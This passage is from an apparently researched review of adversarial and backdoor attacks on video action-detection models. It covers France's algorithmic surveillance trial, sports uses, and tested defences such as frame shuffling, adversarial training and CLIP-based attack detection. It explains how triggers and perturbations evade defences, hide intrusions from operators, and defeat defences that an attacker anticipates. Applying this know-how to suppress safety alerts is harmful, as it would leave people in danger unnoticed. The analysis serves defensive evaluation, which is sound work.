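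Li and colleagues spread their trigger over time. A Fourier transform rewrites a clip as a sum of waves, each spanning the whole picture and the full length of the clip. The attacker strengthens a chosen set of these waves and converts the result back into video. This changes every frame slightly, and no single frame contains the complete trigger. The design is meant to evade defences that inspect frames one by one. They poisoned 20% of the training clips in each class. They report that the attack worked on two datasets of action clips and one of Greek sign language, and that it withstood several existing defences.

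Both studies made the attack easier by adding the triggers to the 32 frames that the classifier would read. A real attacker would normally have to mark the original video without knowing which frames the system will pick. Hammoud and colleagues point out that a trigger in a single frame might then never reach the model. A trigger in a corner of the picture might also be cropped out.

Neither study tested a temporal action detector, and success on clips doesn't show whether the attacks would work on one. If a developer downloaded a backdoored encoder and trained a new head on it, the attacker would no longer control the final classes. The trigger might still make the features of an empty runway resemble those of a javelin throw, but for the attack to work, the new head would also have to turn those features into a detection with a believable start and end.

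To poison the detection data directly, an attacker would need false intervals as well as false labels. In THUMOS14, 20% of the training set is only 40 videos, and the organisers' annotators went through the collection by hand. The much larger collections used to pretrain encoders are harder to check, so they are the more plausible target.

In the French trial, the vendors finished training the software beforehand and it did not keep learning from the cameras, so nobody could have poisoned it by acting out scenes in a station. An attacker would have had to tamper with a vendor's training clips or with a public model that the vendor started from.

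### What France has deployed

The trial began under a law of May 2023, in preparation for the Paris Olympics. The law allowed use of the software only to protect sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree listed eight things the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, entry into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires. The law banned facial recognition and other biometric methods.

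Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events. These included concerts, the Roland-Garros tennis tournament, the Olympic and Paralympic Games, the Cannes film festival and Christmas markets. At its largest, the trial covered about 70 places and 800 cameras.

These systems are related to temporal action detectors, but they differ in ways that matter for an attack. An alert gives the camera, date, time and type of event but no end time, so an attack that moved the end of an action would not change what the operator sees. Several of the eight events also depend more on where people and objects are than on what anyone is doing. The Comité d'évaluation judged the results broadly satisfactory for intrusion, wrong-way movement and crowd density.

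Detecting a fall is closer to action detection, but the software did it badly. The Paris police found that it confused people with any object of similar size, and dropped the function before operational use. In Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. An attack could hardly make this function much worse, so the near-total collapse of mAP on THUMOS14 can't be used to estimate how the French systems would behave under attack.

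The legal basis has changed several times since the evaluation. In April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, ruled that a proposed extension had no link with the transport security bill that contained it, as the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the court. The extension returned in the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, the subject of an Assemblée nationale report, and the trial's end date moved to 2027. A Sénat report found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it.

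In 2026 a public-order law called RIPOST extended the trial again, to 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The government had planned for the software to also cover political events, such as an international summit, and places at lasting risk, such as a tourist site, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, says in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the final law allows its use at such places for three months at a time, renewable for as long as the threat lasts. In September 2026 the list of places was still unknown. The group also cites a police order for matches in Paris in March 2025, so use at sports events continued after the Olympics.

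Shops use software that is closer to action detection because it analyses customers' movements for signs of theft. La Quadrature du Net says the software is still widely used, although the data protection authority and the highest administrative court have found it illegal. The Assemblée nationale passed a bill at first reading that would permit it, but an attempt to add the same rules to the RIPOST law failed.

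Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 14 requires human oversight, including measures to keep overseers aware that they may trust the output too much. Whether these duties apply depends on what a system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification and certain kinds of police work, but it does not clearly cover software that counts people or flags an object without identifying anyone.

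### Missed events, false alarms and human review

RATP's figures for the Olympics show how few alerts mattered. They cover 20 days and up to 300 video streams at a time:

| Event | Alerts | False alarms | Useful to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |
| Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |

Only about one alert in 149 was useful. Many of the others were correct but unimportant, for example when the software flagged a maintenance worker who was allowed on the tracks. The proportion of useful alerts depends heavily on the site and operator. During the Paralympics, the Paris police counted 431 detections, and the command room acted on 55 of them, about one in eight.

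Somebody has to spend time checking each false alarm. Assuming one minute per check, RATP's 516 false alarms would have taken about 26 minutes a day. If an attack multiplied them by ten, the checks would take more than four hours a day. SNCF had added no staff for the trial because early tests produced few alerts, so it had little spare capacity for such an increase.

Large camera networks can tolerate only very low false-alarm rates. ActEV's main score allows 0.1 false alarms per minute of video for each activity, which would mean 30 a minute per activity across 300 streams. Operators in the French trial avoided too many alerts by setting strict thresholds. RATP, for instance, set its threshold for crowd speed so high that the software raised no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. But when a real event's score only just exceeds a strict threshold, a small drop in that score is enough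 to suppress the alert.

The harm from a missed event varies far more. One SNCF alert was for a person in a closed railway tunnel, and another was for somebody on the tracks at the Gare du Nord. An attack that hid either would have left a person in danger. Usually, though, an attack that suppressed every alert would have hidden nothing that staff needed to act on. The trial led to very few arrests or fines, and none at RATP or in Cannes.

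Human review protects much better against invented events than against hidden ones. At RATP, trained staff in a separate room looked at each alert, checked neighbouring cameras if they suspected an error, and worked in pairs when in doubt. A small perturbation that fooled the software would leave the picture looking normal, so a reviewer would see an empty platform and dismiss the alert. If the attack hid a real intrusion, the reviewer would get no alert. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, so someone would see the intrusion only if they happened to be watching the right camera.

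The statistics might also not reveal an attack that hid events. Measuring misses requires people to watch the video independently of the software, and the operators in the trial rarely did so. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed case. The Paris police made no such check until the Comité d'évaluation asked about one site. Only two patrols had passed there, and the software had detected both. The committee would have liked staff to stage intrusions, small fires and abandoned bags to test whether the software detected them. Without regular tests of this kind, an operator does not know the software's normal miss rate and has no baseline for recognising an increase caused by an attack.

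False alarms can also lead to misses indirectly. The committee warned that too many of them make operators lose confidence in the software. When heavy rain disrupted detection at the start of the Olympics, staff temporarily switched it off on some cameras. An attacker who caused enough false alarms might get the same result, although the trial did not demonstrate this.

### Sport

Sports organisations can use event detection to cut highlights, compile statistics, prepare teams and help referees. Besides action spotting, SoccerNet's 2025 challenges included identifying on-ball actions and the team responsible for each, and judging fouls from several camera views.

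The attack results on THUMOS14 don't transfer directly to such systems. THUMOS14 contains sports, but its videos come from the web, and their cameras, angles and editing vary by uploader. A broadcaster films from known positions and can train a private model on its own archive. If that model uses a public encoder, the attack by Lu and colleagues could in principle reach it, but the attacker would still have to alter the broadcaster's video before the analysis.

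The people who would gain from an error are often not the ones who control the footage. These are plausible cases, not recorded attacks:

| Use | Who usually controls the footage | Who might gain from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Broadcaster or league | Hardly anyone |
| Live statistics | League or data company | Somebody betting on the figure |
| Coaching and scouting | The club, or an opponent that supplies video | The opponent |
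| Officiating | Competition organiser | A team or somebody betting on the result |
| Remote contests | The athlete who uploads the video | The same athlete |

Viewers may miss a clip because of an error in a highlights reel, but an editor can put it back. A wrong statistic matters more if bets depend on it. But a bettor would need help from inside the league or the data company to change the video, and anyone with that access might find it easier to change the statistic directly.

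Officiating leaves the least room for timing errors. To judge offside, officials need to know the moment a player passes the ball. At 25 frames a second, a three-frame error is 0.12 seconds, long enough for a player running at 8 metres a second to cover nearly a metre. That could reverse a close decision. But at the 2022 men's World Cup, FIFA's semi-automated offside system detected this moment with a sensor inside the ball, which changes to the video would not affect.

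An attacker has a better opportunity in coaching if clubs exchange recordings of their matches. A club could perturb its own footage so that an opponent's software missed or mislabelled certain set pieces. The opponent's analysts could still find those set pieces by watching the match, so the attack would work only against a club that relied on the software's list.

Remote contests fit the published attack most closely. An athlete who films an attempt at home and uploads it for automatic scoring has the motive and full control of the file. The most useful error would be an invented repetition or a longer hold, but a judge watching the video would see that it had not happened. Lu and colleagues' attack also mainly destroys detections, which would usually lower the athlete's score. To raise it, the athlete would need a targeted attack on the detector's scores and times.

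## Defences and what they have been tested against

A defender can train the detector differently, alter the video before it reaches the detector, or run a second model to look for signs of an attack. Most published tests of these defences use clip classifiers. Only two appear to use temporal action detectors. Zeng and colleagues tested a training method on accidental damage, and Lu and colleagues tested some input transformations against their own attack.

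### Training on black frames

Zeng and colleagues' method has two parts, FrameDrop and a consistency loss. FrameDrop splits each training video into pairs of an action and the background next to it, then replaces one random frame in each pair with a black one. The black frame can fall in the action or the background, so the detector can't learn that a black frame always means an action. If the 6.6-second javelin throw were paired with the 82.9 seconds of background after it, the black frame would fall in the throw about one time in 14.

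The temporal-robust consistency loss compares the detector's output on the damaged video with its output on the clean one. For each true action, it takes the $K$ candidates whose midpoints lie closest to the action's midpoint, separately for each version of the video, and computes their tIoU with the true action. This gives two lists of overlaps, $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{dam}}$. Their average, $p_{\text{avg}}$, is the target:

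$$L_{\text{TRC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{avg}} \,\|\, p_{\text{dam}}] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{avg}} \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}]\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. Overlaps form a distribution only if the method rescales them to add up to 1. If it does, overlaps of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on clean video and 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15 on damaged video would give a loss of zero. The loss would penalise only changes in the candidates' relative overlaps, so the detector's ordinary losses would have to restore their actual values.

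These are the results in mAP, averaged over all 15 kinds and levels of corruption:

| Detector and encoder | Dataset | Corrupted, ordinary training | Corrupted, new training | Change on clean video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer, VideoMAEv2 | THUMOS14-C | 58.33 | 68.29 | +0.22 |
| TriDet, VideoMAEv2 | THUMOS14-C | 61.10 | 68.28 | +0.44 |
| TemporalMaxer, I3D | THUMOS14-C | 47.82 | 51.95 | +0.32 |
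| ActionFormer, I3D | THUMOS14-C | 50.61 | 53.95 | +0.10 |
| TriDet, I3D | THUMOS14-C | 51.71 | 54.07 | +1.30 |
| TriDet, TSP | ActivityNet-v1.3-C | 15.18 | 17.28 | −0.24 |
| AFSD, I3D | ActivityNet-v1.3-C | 29.56 | 30.78 | +0.37 |
| ActionFormer, TSP | ActivityNet-v1.3-C | 27.79 | 28.41 | −0.49 |
| ActionFormer, VideoMAEv2 | ActivityNet-v1.3-C | 33.93 | 34.17 | −0.03 |

With VideoMAEv2 features, ActionFormer recovered 64% of its lost performance on THUMOS14-C but only 5% on ActivityNet. The length of the corruption may explain the difference. About four fifths of ActionFormer's performance loss on ActivityNet comes from blacking out 5% or 10% of an action. Actions there last about 47 seconds on average, so blacking out 10% removes more than four seconds, and training on single black frames may be poor preparation for a gap that long.

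The type of corruption used in training also matters. Zeng and colleagues found that training TriDet on black frames raised its score on black frames by 12.97 points, while training on blurred frames raised it by only 0.14 points. Training on black frames also helped with all the other corruptions, including blur. However, they did not test the method against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to every frame and produce frames that look nothing like black ones.

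### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a model attacked inputs while it learns. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* writes the aim as

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\delta} J(F_\theta(x + \delta), y)$$

where $F_\theta$ is a model with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct answer and $J$ is the loss. At each training step, an attack on the current model looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. Training then changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked video.

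Training against a four-step attack takes about five forward and backward passes per update instead of one. The extra computation is much greater for a feature-based detector, because its ordinary training never runs the encoder. A four-step attack on the athletics video would need 17,988 backward passes through the encoder each time the video came up in training.

The paper's own method, VFAT-WS, saves time by using a one-step attack, which alone gives weaker protection. To compensate, it separates the fine detail in each frame from the coarse shapes, shifts the detail by several frames and recombines the two. The reasoning is that adversarial noise sits mostly in fine detail, so a model should learn to rely on it less. A further loss rewards the model for giving the same answer on mildly and strongly altered copies of a video. These are the results for a Video Swin Transformer on UCF101,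 where AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 10/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.89% | 3.30% | – |
| Multi-step attack (PGD) | 40.22% | 27.14% | 372 minutes |
| VFAT-WS | 61.65% | 46.15% | 115 minutes |

Some of the paper's other results cannot be correct as reported. On HMDB51, a 3D ResNet-18 trained with PGD classified 15.72% of clean clips correctly but 26.42% of clips under a PGD attack. A working attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a clip unchanged. The clean and attacked scores may come from different settings, so the savings in training time are better established than the gains in robustness.

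These networks would also make poor encoders for a detector, because they take frames of only 112 by 112 pixels and their clean accuracy on UCF101 is far below the roughly 90% of the classifiers that Kim and colleagues attacked. No one appears to have tested an adversarially trained version of VideoMAE or InternVideo2 in a temporal action detector.

Gou and colleagues avoided running the encoder in their defence for moment retrieval. They alternated training between clean features and features with a SNEAK perturbation added, each time with a randomly chosen wording of the query. This gave the best protection in most of their tests. Training against perturbations computed only for the original query left the model vulnerable when the query was reworded.

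Their method trains only the part of the model after the encoder, so the encoder still responds to pixels as before. A detector's head could learn in the same way to handle shifted features that remain distinctive. But if a perturbation gives a javelin throw the same features as an athlete walking back, retraining the head cannot help, because any head returns the same output for the same features. The contrast loss in the Transferable Video Attack (TVA) pushes features towards this overlap. A small pixel change might also move the features further than any perturbation the head was trained on.

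### Changing the video before detection

Input transformations are meant to disrupt the perturbation without spoiling the video. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this by changing the order of the frames. The algorithm builds the new clip $h_2$ frames at a time, copying each run of consecutive frames from a random starting point up to $h_1$ places away in the original. With $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 3$, frames 10 to 12 of the new clip might be frames 14 to 16 of the original. The classifier processes ten shuffled copies, and the defence combines the results.

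The method works because many clip classifiers rely little on motion, while a perturbation loses much of its effect when its frames change position in the clip. Hwang and colleagues took 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that four classifiers had all labelled correctly and replaced each with a single frame repeated throughout. The classifiers still labelled 62% to 69% of them correctly.

They also tested an attack that anticipates the defence, known as expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker maximises the average loss over many random transformations $r$:

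$$\max_{\delta} \ \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(r(x + \delta)), y)\right]$$

The table gives accuracy at a budget of 4/255:

| Classifier | Clean, shuffled | I-FGSM, no defence | I-FGSM, shuffled | EOT, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

For all four classifiers, the EOT attack, which accounts for the shuffling, did less damage than I-FGSM, which does not. An attacker who knew about the defence could still use I-FGSM, so the EOT results do not measure the worst case. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover. But an attacker could also add the same perturbation to every frame, which shuffling would not change. In their tests without a defence, this kind of perturbation cut I3D's accuracy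 to 17.9% and X3D's to 8.3%, but they did not include it in their comparison of defences.

Smoothing did worse than shuffling on I3D. Adding random noise lowered clean accuracy to 77.9%, and accuracy under the I-FGSM attack was 44.4%. Removing the noise before classification raised these figures to 88.3% and 60.1%, but accuracy fell to 31.1% when the attack was designed to account for the defence.

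The newest results, from VCR-Bench, are much less encouraging. Plinskiy and colleagues compute the attack with the defence in place wherever the defence allows it. With a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, average accuracy under I-FGSM was 5.2% without a defence, 5.3% with shuffling, 5.2% with blurring and 3.8% with a temporal median, which replaces each pixel by its median over neighbouring frames. Rotating the picture worked best, at 14.0%. The larger budget may explain part of the difference from the 2021 results.

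Their published comparison covers six simple transformations but not *VideoPure* (2025), which cleans the video with a diffusion model (a generative model trained to remove noise) and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for several intermediate versions. *VideoPure* reports better overall protection than other purification methods, but this result is also for classifiers.

For temporal action detectors, Lu and colleagues tried a mixture of temporal jitter, dropped frames, smoothing and resampling on THUMOS14. They also ran a version in which the attack used EOT to anticipate these changes:

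| Attack | Defence | ActionFormer | TriDet | DyFADet | AdaTAD | Average mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 6.73 | 6.77 | 7.02 | 19.18 | 9.93 |
| MI-FGSM | Not anticipated | 18.2 | 14.2 | 16.6 | 31.2 | 20.1 |
| MI-FGSM | Anticipated | 11.9 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 23.2 | 15.4 |
| TVA | None | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 4.07 | 1.23 |
| TVA | Not anticipated | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| TVA | Anticipated | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 18.9 | 10.1 |

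The transformations restored about a quarter of the clean score against TVA, and about a fifth when the attacker accounted for them. The informed attack was stronger, as expected, but it may not have been the strongest possible, since averaging over random changes usually takes more than the four steps that Lu and colleagues used for detection. They don't report clean mAP with the same transformations, so it is unknown how much the defence lowers accuracy on clean video. If it lowered clean mAP to 40, for instance, few operators would want it.

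### Would shuffling suit a detector?

Shuffling has little direct effect on the reported times, because Hwang and colleagues moved frames by at most 16 places, or about half a second at 30 frames a second. Shifting the whole javelin throw by half a second would still leave a tIoU of about 0.85, but the same shift would lower the tIoU for a one-second action to about 0.3.

Losing the order of events is a bigger problem. A classifier can recognise a javelin throw from the runway and the javelin, but both are also in view before and after the throw, so a detector has to notice a change in what the athlete is doing to find the start. Hwang and colleagues made artificial clips of eight classes that differed only in the direction of motion. Full shuffling reduced accuracy on these clips to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Shuffling would also scramble the optical flow used to compute ActionFormer's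 I3D features.

The ten shuffled copies are also harder for a detector to use. A classifier can average ten sets of class scores, but a detector would have to merge ten lists of detected actions, which may differ in number and timing. It would also have to encode the long video ten times.

A transformation that keeps the frames in order would suit detection better. For example, the system could skip a random number of frames at the start of the video so that the snippets begin in different places. It would then add the skipped time back to every reported start and end. This would disrupt adversarial patterns tuned to one alignment, but probably not those trained to work at every shift.

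### Checking the answer with a second model

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, leave the classifier alone and try to recognise attacked videos. Their method, VLAD, uses CLIP, a public model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP compares 32 frames with the name of every class. VLAD averages the scores over the frames and turns them into probabilities $p_c$, which it compares with the classifier's probabilities $p_a$:

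$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{KL}[p_a \,\|\, p_c] + \mathrm{KL}[p_c \,\|\, p_a]\right)$$

If the classifier labels a video as archery and CLIP labels it as swimming, $\alpha$ is high. VLAD raises a warning when $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold set on clean videos.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested attack detectors against four attacks on four classifiers. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores an attacked video higher than a clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The better version of the VLAD detector, which treats the classifier's top answer as certain, averaged 0.911. A method that looks for changes in the classifier's answer after shuffling averaged 0.645. Its AUC was only 0.211 for one attack on SlowFast, because shuffling usually changed the answer more on clean videos than on attacked ones.

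The attackers had full access to the classifier but did not try to fool CLIP. An attacker who knew about VLAD could add a loss term that keeps $\alpha$ low, for instance by pushing CLIP towards the same wrong label. CLIP's weights are public, and similar models are vulnerable. Lu and colleagues used SigLIP to compute perturbations that overturned an average of 52.75% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers across MVBench.

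Even a low rate of false warnings would burden the staff of a large network. If VLAD checked 300 streams every ten seconds and flagged 1% of clean windows, staff would get 18 false warnings a minute.

For a temporal action detector, VLAD could compare each reported label with the frames inside its interval. This might detect a long jump relabelled as a pole vault. It would be less likely to detect a throw reported three seconds late, because the frames on either side show the same athlete and runway. If an attack hid an action, there would be no interval to check, so VLAD would also have to run CLIP over the supposed background to look for missing actions.

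### Choosing a more robust network

An operator could also start from a network that resists attacks better. VCR-Bench gives the following averages over its attacks on 100 Kinetics-400 clips:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 26.98% | 68.89% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 28.59% | 66.02% |
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 40.38% | 49.50% |
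| VideoMAE | 76.70% | 23.73% | 69.06% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 28.45% | 54.91% |
| TSM with non-local layers | 62.64% | 22.41% | 64.22% |

TAdaFormer is 6.8 points less accurate than UniFormerV2 on clean clips but 13.4 points more accurate under attack. Of the 19 classifiers, TAdaFormer has the third-highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack, so high clean accuracy does not always go with weak robustness.

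The two versions of TSM offer some support for Plinskiy and colleagues' view that how a network combines evidence across frames matters more than its broad type. One version has non-local layers, which let distant points in the video influence one another. Its clean accuracy is nearly the same as the other version's, but attacks on it succeed more often. Other comparisons are less clear, because the networks also differ in size and pretraining, and small gaps on 100 clips may be due to chance.

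VideoMAE and VideoMAEv2, which many temporal action detectors use, were not especially robust in this test. A detector built on TAdaFormer might do better, but its neck and head would combine the frames again, and differently, so it might not keep the advantage.

### A sound test for detectors

An attacker may learn about a defence from a paper, a product description or leaked code, and can then compute the perturbation with the defence included. A test that ignores this possibility measures only how well the defence stops attacks designed for a different system. For a temporal action detector, a sound test would need at least these runs:

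| Run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Clean video, with and without the defence | The accuracy that the defence costs |
| Random noise at the same budget | The damage from noise that nobody optimised |
| Attack on the public encoder, ignoring the defence | Protection against an uninformed attacker |
| Attack on the public encoder, anticipating the defence | Protection against an informed attacker without the detector |
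| Attack through the defence, encoder and head | The worst case, with full knowledge |

For every run, researchers should report mAP with its tIoU thresholds, missed and false actions at a score cut-off fixed on clean video, and errors in start and end times. A defence that restores mAP at a tIoU threshold of 0.3 could still leave start and end times too inaccurate for a coach to use. Processing time also matters, since a defence that runs the encoder ten times may be too slow for live cameras.

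If an informed attack does less damage than an uninformed one, researchers should improve the informed attack before drawing conclusions about the defence. They should add steps until mAP stops falling, then raise the perturbation budget. A budget large enough to turn every frame grey should make any detector fail, so if a detector still scores well, the attack is probably faulty.

Finally, the undefended detector should reach its published accuracy. AdaTAD fell well short of that in Lu and colleagues' study, and a defence tested on a weaker version might work better or worse on a detector that performs as published.
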